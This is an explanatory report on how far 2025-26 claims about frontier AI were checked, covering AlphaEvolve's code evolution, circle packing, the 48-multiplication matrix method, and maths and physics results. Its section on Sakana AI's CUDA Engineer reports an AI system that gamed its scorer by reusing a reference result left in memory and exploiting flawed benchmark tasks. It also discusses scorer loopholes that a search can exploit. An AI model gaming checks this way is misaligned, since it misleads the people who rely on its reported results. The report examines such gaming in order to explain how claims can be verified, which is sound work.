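# What frontier AI models could do in 2025: algorithm discovery, physics research, large programs and benchmark scores, and how far the claims were checked

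## What was claimed for AI models in 2025, and what would it take to check it?

In 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies building the most capable AI models said their models could discover new algorithms, contribute to research in physics and mathematics, write large working programs, and get top scores on the tests researchers use to measure AI. The companies published results that anyone could check on a laptop for some of these claims, but the public had only the company's word for others. By December 2026, later work had confirmed some of the claims, narrowed others and surpassed many.

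### Models, agents and scaffolds

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on neurons and arranged in layers. Each unit combines the numbers it receives and passes the result to the next layer. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It runs the network on examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A large language model is a neural network that developers first train on very large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. They then train it further to answer questions, reason and use tools. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-5 was a frontier model in 2025 but is no longer one in December 2026.

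On its own, a language model turns one piece of text into another. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, taking actions (running code, editing files, searching the web) and receiving the results. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and repeated attempts. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, an agent from Google DeepMind. One part writes a solution to a mathematical problem, a second looks for errors and a third revises, and the cycle repeats until the second part approves the solution or the attempts run out. All three parts call the same kind of underlying model. A result that a headline credits to "the model" may therefore depend a good deal on the scaffold.

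Developers had long improved models mainly by making them larger. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, attribute many of the biggest gains of the following year instead to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The developer gives the model a mathematics or coding problem, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to a correct solution. Models trained this way, known as reasoning models, write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and they solve harder problems when they can use more computing power to answer.

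Developers also gave models better tools and let them run longer. One common measure of progress is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete in half its attempts. Bengio and colleagues report that this length rose from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year on a set of software and reasoning tasks, but that success rates on realistic workplace tasks stayed low.

### The claims

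Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2025) makes the best-known claim about algorithms. It describes a system in which language models propose programs and an automatic scorer selects which ones to build on. It reports that the system found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, an improvement on an algorithm from 1969.

OpenAI and a group of outside scientists published case studies of GPT-5's work in physics. In one, according to Scientific American's *What Does GPT-5 Have to Say about Black Holes, Math Puzzles*, the model worked through the mathematics of waves around black holes and reached results that physicists already knew to be correct. In February 2026, physicists made the bolder claim that GPT-5.2 Pro had conjectured a new formula about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force.

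Claims about programming also grew. By late 2025, models could create small working apps from scratch, and in early 2026 Anthropic reported that a team of its agents had written a compiler for the programming language C.

Some of the claims are about scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that the leading models score over 90% on undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. Once several models score close to the maximum, the benchmark can no longer be used to distinguish between them, which researchers call saturation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that models now improve so fast that most benchmarks are informative only briefly.

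### Correctness, novelty, autonomy and importance

Checking a claim of this kind means asking whether the result is correct, whether it is new and whether it matters to anyone. It also means finding out how much of the work the model did itself and how much people contributed by choosing the problem, giving hints or repairing the output.

A result can be correct and produced by the model alone without being new or important. Suppose a company announces that its model has proved an inequality about triangles that a website lists as unsolved. A computer checks every step of the proof and finds no error. The logs show that an employee typed in the question and left the model alone for six hours. A month later, a reader finds the same proof in a school mathematics journal from 1962, and geometers remark that no other results depend on the inequality.

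The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems. Aletheia solved one that a public database listed as open, but Feng and colleagues then learned that the problem was nearly identical to a question in a 2012 selection test for China's school Olympiad team.

They propose to rate AI-assisted mathematics on two separate scales. One records autonomy: H for primarily human work, C for collaboration, and A for essentially autonomous work. The other runs from 0 (negligible novelty) through 2 (publishable in a research journal) to 4 (a landmark breakthrough). They rate a paper on certain constants in arithmetic geometry, whose mathematical content came entirely from the system, as A2, and four of the system's answers to Erdős's problems as only A0. In February 2026 they knew of no autonomous result that came near level 3. That judgement was out of date by September,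 when OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

This scheme rates novelty and significance on one scale, which is convenient but hides cases where they differ, such as a new theorem that nobody needs. Autonomy is the hardest of the four to judge from outside, because the evidence is in logs that companies rarely publish in full. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends rating autonomy from the human interventions that observers recorded, weighted by how much each one mattered. Supplying the decisive idea is a much larger intervention than replacing a bottle of reagent, and a system should get no credit for reasoning that experts corrected without saying so.

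### Kinds of check

The table orders six kinds of check by how little trust in the claimant they require.

| Kind of check | Correctness | Novelty | Autonomy | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation that anyone can repeat | Settles it | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Proof checked by computer | Settles it for the formal statement | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Repeat of the work by outsiders | Strong evidence | No evidence | Strong, if they rerun the whole process | Some, if they put the result to use |
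| Grading by an official body or outside tester | Strong evidence | Only if graders search the literature | Only if graders control the conditions | Only if graders are experts in the field |
| Judgement of co-authors | Moderate evidence | Moderate evidence | First-hand, but from interested parties | Weak evidence |
| The company's own report | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |

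The ranking applies only to correctness. The two strongest checks don't measure novelty or importance, so people who know the field have to judge those. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) adds that experts also need to judge the range of conditions under which an approximation is valid, which matters a great deal in physics.

**Calculation.** Many problems are hard to solve but easy to check. One of AlphaEvolve's results is an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11-dimensional space that all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. If every sphere has radius 1, a reader with the coordinates only has to confirm that each centre is at distance 2 from the centre of the middle sphere and that no two centres are closer together than 2. A short program can check all 175,528 pairs in seconds. The arithmetic should be exact, since rounding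 could hide a tiny overlap. The reader doesn't need to trust the model, the scorer or Google. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents a benchmark of research problems that are also hard to solve but easy to check. Programs grade the answers by comparing numbers at high precision and by testing whether an answer meets the stated constraints.

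**Computer-checked proof.** Most theorems cover infinitely many cases, so a computer can't check them one by one. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write proofs that a computer checks step by step. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used data-compression library, to Lean, ran the existing tests, and then proved the code correct. The proof covers every possible input, not only those somebody thought to test.

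The weak point is the translation into Lean. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes the author's claim, the artefact that the computer runs, and the resulting verdict. Lean guarantees the step from artefact to verdict, but not the step from claim to artefact. If a translator writes "prime" where the author wrote "odd", the file still compiles. Lean also sets the greatest lower bound of an empty set of real numbers to 0, although ordinary mathematics leaves it undefined, so a theorem about an object that does not exist can look sound. Software cannot remove the problem entirely, because no algorithm can always tell whether a translation is faithful.

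OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution is the most prominent case. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Lean code with the written paper and found that they do not correspond. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, so the theorem probably holds, but the computer did not check the argument given in the paper.

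The same mistake also happens without Lean. Mathematicians graded 200 of Aletheia's answers to Erdős's problems and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those answered the question Erdős meant. The other 50 relied on an interpretation of the wording that left the problem with no mathematical content.

A computer-checked proof also does not show that a theorem is new. The theorem's absence from Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, does not show this either. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) explains that Mathlib lacks many trivial theorems that nobody has bothered to add and many published ones that nobody has yet translated into Lean.

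In practice, formal checking may also cover only some of the results. In October 2026 OpenAI published a repository that now holds 719 mathematical manuscripts by an experimental model, with versions of about 42% of the main results in the proof-checking language Lean. A day after the release, the company withdrew three further manuscripts because of a sign error (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026), and it revised fourteen others.

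"Reproducible" has at least three meanings, which *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes. Outsiders can rebuild the released files, rerun the process that produced them, or reconstruct the argument. Rebuilding shows that the files are complete and pass their checks. Reconstruction gives a second opinion on the mathematics. Only a rerun gives evidence of how autonomously the model worked, and it is the check that companies most often make impossible. The computer scientist Prithviraj Ammanabrolu told Scientific American that the GPT-5 case studies gave too little detail for anyone to repeat them. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI reported using about 10,000 agents at once and generating 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) with a model it had not released. Approval by a second language model does not reproduce a result, because both models can misread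 a claim in the same way.

How far a score can be trusted depends largely on who sets the questions and who controls the conditions. In July 2025 OpenAI said that an experimental model had scored 35 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, this was an internal test, and three former medallists graded the proofs. Their marks are good evidence that the proofs were right, but they could not tell from the proofs alone whether the model had worked without internet access or other tools. Google DeepMind also reached a gold-medal score that summer, and the Olympiad's coordinators marked its answers.

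First Proof, a challenge that mathematicians launched in February 2026, is a more independent test. The organisers wrote ten research-level questions unlikely to be in any model's training data and gave entrants a week to answer them (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). A later round graded correctness, exposition and attribution separately. One system, ProofCouncil, met the standard for correctness on nine problems and earned full marks for exposition on four.

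The scientists who worked with a model know best what they typed and what came back. According to the gluon formula paper, as quoted by a Lean user in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured the formula, an internal OpenAI model proved it, and a check by hand confirmed it with a standard recursive method. Other physicists can repeat the hand check but not the first two steps, so the account of who did what rests on the co-authors' testimony. Such testimony is not neutral. Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that mathematicians now have an incentive to overstate AI's contribution to their work, because doing so brings publicity.

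Google DeepMind said in its AlphaEvolve announcement that a scheduling rule the system found recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and that another improvement it found cut the training time of the Gemini models by 1%. Google is well placed to measure both figures, and they may well be accurate, but nobody else can inspect the data centres to check them.

The same problem can arise in pure mathematics, where outsiders can normally check everything. In October 2026 OpenAI said that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework that underlies much of particle physics. The company has given the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Other mathematicians cannot check the proof until then.

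## How does a language model search for a new algorithm?

AlphaEvolve uses code evolution, a search in which language models rewrite programs and a scorer selects among them. The scorer is an ordinary program that runs each candidate and gives it a numerical score. Code evolution therefore suits only problems where a computer can grade the answers. It cannot help with a chemistry problem if somebody has to mix chemicals by hand to test each idea.

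The model's weights stay fixed throughout the search, while a database of programs and their scores grows. Each prompt includes a few entries from that database.

### The loop

A person starts a run by supplying the scorer and a starting program. Comments in the starting program mark the only blocks that the model may rewrite. Google DeepMind requires the starting program to be complete, but a marked function can be as crude as a single line that returns a constant. The person can also give the model equations, advice or research papers.

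In each round, the software draws from the database one program to improve, called the parent, and a few others as inspiration, and builds a prompt from them. In an example from Google DeepMind, the programs train an image classifier. The prompt contains the parent, which reached 86.2% accuracy, and an earlier program that reached 79.6%, along with a request for a new idea. The software can also vary the wording of its instructions at random, and a separate evolutionary process can improve them.

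The model usually replies with edits to the parent. Each edit contains an exact copy of a passage of the code and its replacement. In the classifier example, the reply increases the number of blocks in the neural network from three to six and changes the training method. In 2025, AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and supplied most of the ideas, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro, which supplied occasional better ones.

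The software applies the edits to make a child program, then runs the scorer on it. Because scoring can be slow, the user can put easy tests first, so that bad programs drop out before the slower tests. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity. The software saves promising children in the database with their scores, and they can then become parents. Many rounds run at the same time on different machines.

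If the database always supplied the highest-scoring program as the parent, the search would soon get stuck. Every child would be a variation on the same idea, and an idea that scored badly at first but had more room to improve would never be developed. Google DeepMind says two older techniques inspired its solution. MAP-Elites sorts programs into bins by some feature, such as length, and keeps the best program in each bin, so a short program can survive even if a long one has a higher score. Island models divide the programs into populations that evolve mostly on their own and occasionally exchange members, which stops one early success from taking over every population. Scoring programs on several measures also adds variety, even if the user cares about only one of them, because programs that do well on different measures often work in different ways.

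Google DeepMind's earlier system, FunSearch, introduced in 2023, ran this kind of loop on a smaller scale. By the company's own comparison, FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can evolve files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language. FunSearch used millions of samples from small models, and AlphaEvolve needs only thousands from larger ones.

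A system that tests fewer candidates can spend longer scoring each one. FunSearch needed a scorer that finished within 20 minutes on one processor, but AlphaEvolve can spend about 100 hours of computing time on each program. At those limits, scoring a million FunSearch programs would take 38 years of processor time, and scoring a thousand AlphaEvolve programs would take about 11.

### Packing 26 circles

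One problem AlphaEvolve worked on was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1. The circles could differ in size but not overlap, and the aim was to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The previous record was 2.634, and Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve raised it to about 2.6358.

A candidate answer gives two coordinates and a radius for each of the 26 circles, 78 numbers in all. The scorer checks that no radius is negative and that every circle lies inside the square. A circle with centre (x, y) and radius r is inside the square if both x and y are between r and 1 − r. The scorer also checks all 325 pairs of circles for overlaps. Two circles don't overlap if the distance between their centres is at least the sum of their radii. If the answer passes every check, its score is the sum of the 26 radii. Otherwise the scorer rejects it.

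A crude starting program might place 25 circles of radius 0.1 in five rows of five, which reach all four sides of the square, and then put the last circle in a gap between four others. The largest circle that fits there has a radius of 0.1 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.041, so this program would score about 2.541.

The following edit is illustrative and does not come from a real run. The original code is:

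```
centres = grid_plus_gap()
radii = [0.1] * 25 + [0.041]
```

The model replaces it with:

```
centres = grid_plus_gap()
radii = best_radii(centres)
for attempt in range(10000):
    moved = shift_slightly(centres)
    new_radii = best_radii(moved)
    if sum(new_radii) > sum(radii):
        centres, radii = moved, new_radii
```

The model would also have to write the two new functions. One moves the centres a little at random. The other finds the radii with the largest sum for a given set of centres. Standard software can do this because, once the centres are fixed, every condition is a simple linear inequality. The old program could produce only one packing, but the new one tries 10,000 small changes and keeps those that improve the packing. If even one does, the child scores higher than its parent. A later edit might start from a different layout or make the shifts smaller as the packing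 improves.

### Builders, searchers and general methods

This edit changes the code from building a packing directly to searching for one. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, explain when each approach works. Their team, which included the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems.

Evolving a program that builds the object makes sense if the best object is regular. For example, the Hoffman–Singleton graph has as many links as a network of 50 points can have without closed loops of three or four links, and a short program can build it. A search that adds and removes single links can easily get stuck on an irregular network that no single change improves. A search through short programs is more likely to find the Hoffman–Singleton graph.

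Other objects are irregular, and no short program describes them. Georgiev and colleagues look for these using what they call search mode. Each evolved program receives the best object found so far and has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on it. The program's score is the score of the best object it finds. Calling a language model takes far more computation than testing one packing, but in search mode a single call can produce a program that tests millions of them.

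Programs that make large changes tend to do best early in the search, and programs that make fine adjustments tend to do best near the end. The final object may therefore come from several programs run in sequence. Anyone can still check the object, but it may be hard to understand how the programs found it.

In generaliser mode, one program has to solve the problem for every size. For circle packing, the scorer might run the same program on 10, 26 and 50 circles and then combine the results. Georgiev and colleagues used this mode to look for small Kakeya sets. In three dimensions, a Kakeya set is a set of points in a grid with p points along each side, where p is a prime number. It contains a complete line in every direction, and a line that leaves the grid on one side re-enters on the opposite side. The aim is to use as few points as possible.

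AlphaEvolve found a construction that works for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It needs at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. For p = 13, that is 697 of the grid's 2,197 points. The two largest terms match those of a known construction, so the improvement is slight.

A good average score over many primes does not prove that a construction works for every prime. Deep Think, another Google DeepMind system, found a proof for the three-dimensional case, and a third system, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean. The proof for four dimensions was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. They found that AlphaEvolve generalised better when they showed it good solutions only for small sizes.

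### Why everything depends on the scorer

The search keeps whatever raises the score, even if the person who wrote the scorer would call it cheating. Such cheating is easy in circle packing. Computers store most decimals with tiny rounding errors, so their standard arithmetic gives 0.3 − 0.1 as slightly less than 0.2. A scorer with no tolerance for these errors would therefore reject the five-by-five grid, whose circles touch exactly.

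Suppose the scorer's author fixes this by allowing overlaps of up to 0.001. Every radius can then grow by 0.0005, which adds 0.013 to the sum. This worthless gain is about seven times the improvement AlphaEvolve found. With a tolerance of one billionth, enlarging the radii would add only 0.000000013.

Georgiev and colleagues found such loopholes in their experiments. Some of their problems require a condition to hold everywhere, for example that a function is never negative. A scorer can test the function at only a limited number of points, so the search may find a function that is negative between those points.

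A scorer can also be accurate but give the search too little guidance. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that each touches all the others. Counting the pairs that touch would measure success correctly, but an arrangement that nearly worked would score no better than one that was far off. The mathematicians got better results, and faster, with a score based on the distances between the cylinders.

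Another way to reduce the risk is to limit what the evolved code controls. The scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centres only ranks the machines left after existing software has ruled out those that can't run the job. A bad rule could therefore waste capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine that can't run it. Google DeepMind also tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used.

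### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a code-evolution system whose scorer turned out to have serious faults. The system wrote kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. It tried to write faster versions of operations in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, using CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics processors. The scorer compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and timed the kernel.

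Sakana AI claimed that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster, as Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported a much smaller median speed-up of 1.52 times on the 186 of 250 tasks where the system at least matched PyTorch.

Sakana AI published the kernels, so outsiders could run them. The Twitter user @main_horse ran them and helped show that the system had got around the correctness check by exploiting how the scorer handled memory.

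The tasks came from a benchmark called KernelBench. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common exploit of this type. The scorer runs the original operation, which leaves the correct answer in memory, and then runs the new kernel, which does nothing. If the scorer reads the kernel's output from the same part of memory, it gets the correct answer, so the kernel passes the test and is recorded as extremely fast.

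Sakana AI had already noticed some cheating before the announcement. Halfacree reported that the company threw out early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. After the outside test, Lange and colleagues amended their paper to credit @main_horse and wrote that the memory exploit had worked in "a small percentage of cases". In a statement that Halfacree quoted on 24 February, the company also admitted that the system could exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks, apologised to readers and promised revised results.

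In the September revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the flawed tasks.

Some of the kernels that benefited from these flaws gave correct answers. One task includes a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. Each list in this task contains only one number, so its share is always 1. The remaining steps only transform that 1, so the final answer is the same for every input. The system's kernel filled in the 1 and ran 124 times faster than PyTorch. In another task, the PyTorch version multiplied by a diagonal matrix inefficiently, and a kernel that fixed this was 51 times faster. Neither speed-up would help someone whose original code already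 avoided the unnecessary work.

These flaws affected the results that Sakana AI advertised most. The February paper highlighted four kernels that combine several operations, with speed-ups of 7 to 85 times, and the tasks for all four are on the September list of flawed tasks. The company could have avoided some of this, because METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had identified about 40 problematic KernelBench tasks a few days before the February announcement. Lange and colleagues knew of METR's work but kept all 250 tasks so that they could compare their results with earlier ones.

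For the revised paper, Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark that tests kernels with varied inputs and starting conditions and measures their speed in several ways. Their best kernels on it ran up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch, though some lost their advantage on input sizes that the search had not used.

The original kernels are still available, and other researchers now screen them before using them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a comparison on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers took the fastest kernel that Sakana AI had marked as correct and reviewed its code. If the kernel gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

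## Is the 48-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices correct, new and useful?

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The textbook method for multiplying two matrices A and B pairs each row of A with each column of B, multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. For two 2×2 matrices, the top-left entry of the product is a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, where a₁₂ is the entry in row 1 and column 2 of A. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications and one addition, so the product takes eight multiplications and four additions. For two 4×4 matrices, the textbook method takes 64 multiplications and 48 additions.

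AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. The method it improved on, which dates from 1969, needs 49.

### Why multiplications count

Counting only multiplications makes sense because a method for small matrices also works on large ones. If A and B are 2,000×2,000 matrices, a programmer can cut each into four 1,000×1,000 blocks and treat it as a 2×2 matrix whose entries are blocks. Adding two blocks takes a million additions, but multiplying them the textbook way takes a billion multiplications and almost as many additions. So even though a modern processor multiplies two numbers about as fast as it adds them, a method that saves one block multiplication can use many extra block additions and still be faster.

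Unlike with ordinary numbers, the order in which blocks are multiplied matters. For numbers, 3 × 5 equals 5 × 3, but for two matrices X and Y, the products XY and YX are usually different. A method that works on blocks must therefore never swap the order of the factors.

### Strassen's seven products

In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications. It first computes these products:

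```
p₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
p₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁
p₃ = a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂)
p₄ = a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁)
p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂
p₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
p₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)
```

It then adds and subtracts them to get the four entries of the answer:

```
c₁₁ = p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇
c₁₂ = p₃ + p₅
c₂₁ = p₂ + p₄
c₂₂ = p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆
```

The top-right entry is the easiest to check. Expanding p₃ + p₅ gives a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, leaving a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, as the textbook rule requires. The method also works on blocks, because the entries of A are to the left of the entries of B in every product.

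Strassen's method uses 18 additions and subtractions, while the textbook method uses four. For blocks of 1,000×1,000, the 14 extra ones take 14 million operations, but avoiding one block multiplication saves about two billion.

A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks. Strassen's method multiplies two such matrices with seven block multiplications. Using the method again for each block multiplication takes seven multiplications of numbers, for a total of 7 × 7 = 49.

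The same trick works for matrices of any size. If a matrix has n = 2ᵏ rows, halving its sides k times leads to 7ᵏ multiplications. This equals n^(log₂7), or about n^2.8074, whereas the textbook method takes n³. A 4×4 method with 48 multiplications splits each side into four each time and needs n^(log₄48), or about n^2.7925.

### Rank-one terms, and how to check them

Strassen's method and AlphaEvolve's have the same form, which Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* writes as

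AB = L₁(A)R₁(B)P₁ + L₂(A)R₂(B)P₂ + … + Lᵣ(A)Rᵣ(B)Pᵣ.

Each L is a sum of the entries of A multiplied by fixed coefficients, and each R is the same for B. Each P is a table showing how much of the product of L and R is added to each entry of the answer. In Strassen's p₅, for example, L is a₁₁ + a₁₂ and R is b₂₂. P has −1 in the top-left corner, 1 in the top-right corner and 0 elsewhere, because the method subtracts p₅ when computing c₁₁ and adds it when computing c₁₂. Multiplying an entry by a fixed coefficient does not count as a multiplication, so a method with r terms needs r multiplications.

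Mathematicians call each of these a rank-one term. The name comes from tensors, which here are three-dimensional arrays of numbers. The rule for multiplying 4×4 matrices can be written as a 16×16×16 array of zeros and ones, with one direction for the entries of A, one for B and one for the answer. A rank-one array is a three-dimensional multiplication table built from three lists of 16 numbers, where each cell is the product of one number from each list. The rank of the tensor is the smallest number of rank-one arrays that add up to it, which is also the smallest number of multiplications a method of this form can use. Nobody knows the rank even for 3×3 matrices.

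To check a method, a reader expands the sum and compares it with the textbook rule. Each of the 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 combinations of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of the answer has a coefficient, which must be 1 for the 64 combinations the textbook rule uses and 0 for the other 4,032. These conditions are called the Brent equations, and if they all hold, the method is correct for every pair of matrices. Each coefficient is a sum of 48 products of three known numbers, so a computer can check them all in a fraction of a second.

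A multiplication method's coefficients must be exact. Epoch AI, which invites solvers to submit methods with 47 terms, accepts only whole numbers and exact fractions, not decimals. Google DeepMind published its 48 terms with exact coefficients, so the method's correctness is not in dispute. Outside mathematicians have since analyzed the terms and rewritten them in other forms.

### What AlphaEvolve evolved

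AlphaEvolve's language models did not write down the 48 terms. They rewrote a program that searches for them, and the program found the terms.

Each term in a 48-term method needs 16 coefficients for L, 16 for R and 16 for P, so the method has 48 × 48 = 2,304 unknown coefficients. That leaves far too many possibilities to try one by one. Even for 3×3 matrices, the possible methods outnumber the atoms in the universe, the DeepMind researcher Alhussein Fawzi told Quanta Magazine in *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication*.

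The starting program therefore used the technique used to train neural networks. It filled the terms with random complex numbers and adjusted them step by step to bring their sum closer to the correct tensor. Such a run can easily end with a sum that is only nearly right, or with coefficients such as 0.4987 that solve the equations only approximately.

The language models changed most parts of this program. Their edits made the starting numbers smaller, added random noise to help the search escape dead ends, and sometimes replaced coefficients with random values. They also added a penalty for large coefficients and another for coefficients far from a multiple of 0.5. The second penalty grew stronger during the run, so the search could explore freely at first and settle near those multiples later. Several of these techniques are common in machine learning. Google DeepMind reports that the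 published version took 15 successive edits.

The scorer ran each program many times on a chosen set of matrix sizes, with different random starts. For each size, it recorded the smallest number of terms the program reached and how often it reached that number. Before checking a result, the scorer rounded every coefficient to the nearest integer or half-integer, so an approximate solution could not pass as an exact one. The researchers also asked for such coefficients in the prompt. For 4×4 matrices they began with a simple program, though for some other sizes they got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting program.

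### How new is it?

Google DeepMind claims that AlphaEvolve found the first method that multiplies 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, and that this was the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years. A complex number has the form x + yi, where i is the square root of −1. The claim is narrow because methods with 48 or fewer multiplications already existed under other conditions.

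DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor found a 47-multiplication method in 2022, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. This makes the Brent equations easier to satisfy, because a coefficient that should be 0 can come out as any even number and one that should be 1 can come out as any odd number. In ordinary arithmetic, a coefficient of 2 where there should be a 0 makes the answer wrong.

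An older method, by Shmuel Winograd, works for ordinary numbers and also takes 48 multiplications. The mathematics blog cp4space (2022) called it little known and pointed out that it needs numbers whose order does not matter. It rests on this identity:

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

The right-hand side has three multiplications and the left has two, but two of the three can be reused. The product x₁x₂ depends only on a row of A, and y₁y₂ only on a column of B, so a program can compute each once and use it for every entry in that row or column of the answer. Each of the 16 entries then needs two multiplications of its own, which makes 32. The four rows and four columns need two each, which adds 16 and brings the total to 48.

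But expanding the bracket produces y₂x₂, and the identity needs x₂y₂. These are equal for numbers but usually not for blocks. Winograd's method therefore works on a 4×4 matrix of numbers but cannot be applied repeatedly to blocks, so it cannot speed up the multiplication of large matrices. Google DeepMind acknowledges in a footnote that methods like this exist.

A stronger challenge to the claim is that Igor Kaporin published a 48-term method for complex matrices in November 2024, six months before the AlphaEvolve announcement. He found it by solving the Brent equations with nonlinear least squares, a conventional numerical technique. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) treats his method as valid. Epoch AI still credits AlphaEvolve with the first 48-term method, but by these dates Kaporin's came earlier.

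AlphaEvolve's method is new, although Kaporin's method, which also uses 48 multiplications, came earlier. Mathematicians regard two methods as equivalent if certain standard changes of coordinates turn one into the other. Moran and colleagues proved that no such change can remove the complex numbers from Kaporin's method. They can be removed from AlphaEvolve's, which is an advantage and also shows that the two methods are not equivalent.

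### The objection about complex numbers

That advantage was not known when AlphaEvolve was announced. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubted that the method had any practical value. Most applications use real numbers, but AlphaEvolve's published method needs complex multiplications even when both matrices are real, and each complex multiplication takes three real ones. *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025) calculates that the method would need between 50 real multiplications, if only one of the 48 was complex, and 144, if all of them were, which is more than the 49 in Strassen's method. Davis thought the method might help with huge products of complex matrices at high precision, but that such cases were rare.

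Davis's point was right about the published version, but it lasted only weeks. Three French researchers removed the complex numbers in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, which Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic posted in June 2025 and revised in 2026. They used a standard fact about matrices. If U, V and W are matrices with inverses, then

(U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) = U⁻¹(AB)W.

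V and its inverse cancel in the middle, so one can transform A and B, multiply them with any 48-term method, and undo the transformation at the end. Since U, V and W are fixed, they change only the coefficients inside each L, R and P, and the number of terms stays at 48. Dumas and his co-authors found a choice of U, V and W that removes every i from the coefficients.

Their version uses only rational coefficients and divides only by 2, so it works for real numbers, fractions and any other number system in which halving is possible. It doesn't work modulo 2, where 2 equals 0, but AlphaTensor's 47-term method covers that case. The three researchers found their transformation partly by exploiting symmetries in AlphaEvolve's terms. Moran and colleagues later gave a systematic procedure that decides whether such a transformation exists and constructs it if it does. They also proved that no equivalent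 of AlphaEvolve's method has only whole-number coefficients.

### When does 48 beat 49?

The rational version has a lower exponent than Strassen's method, so it must win for large enough matrices. How large depends on the additions.

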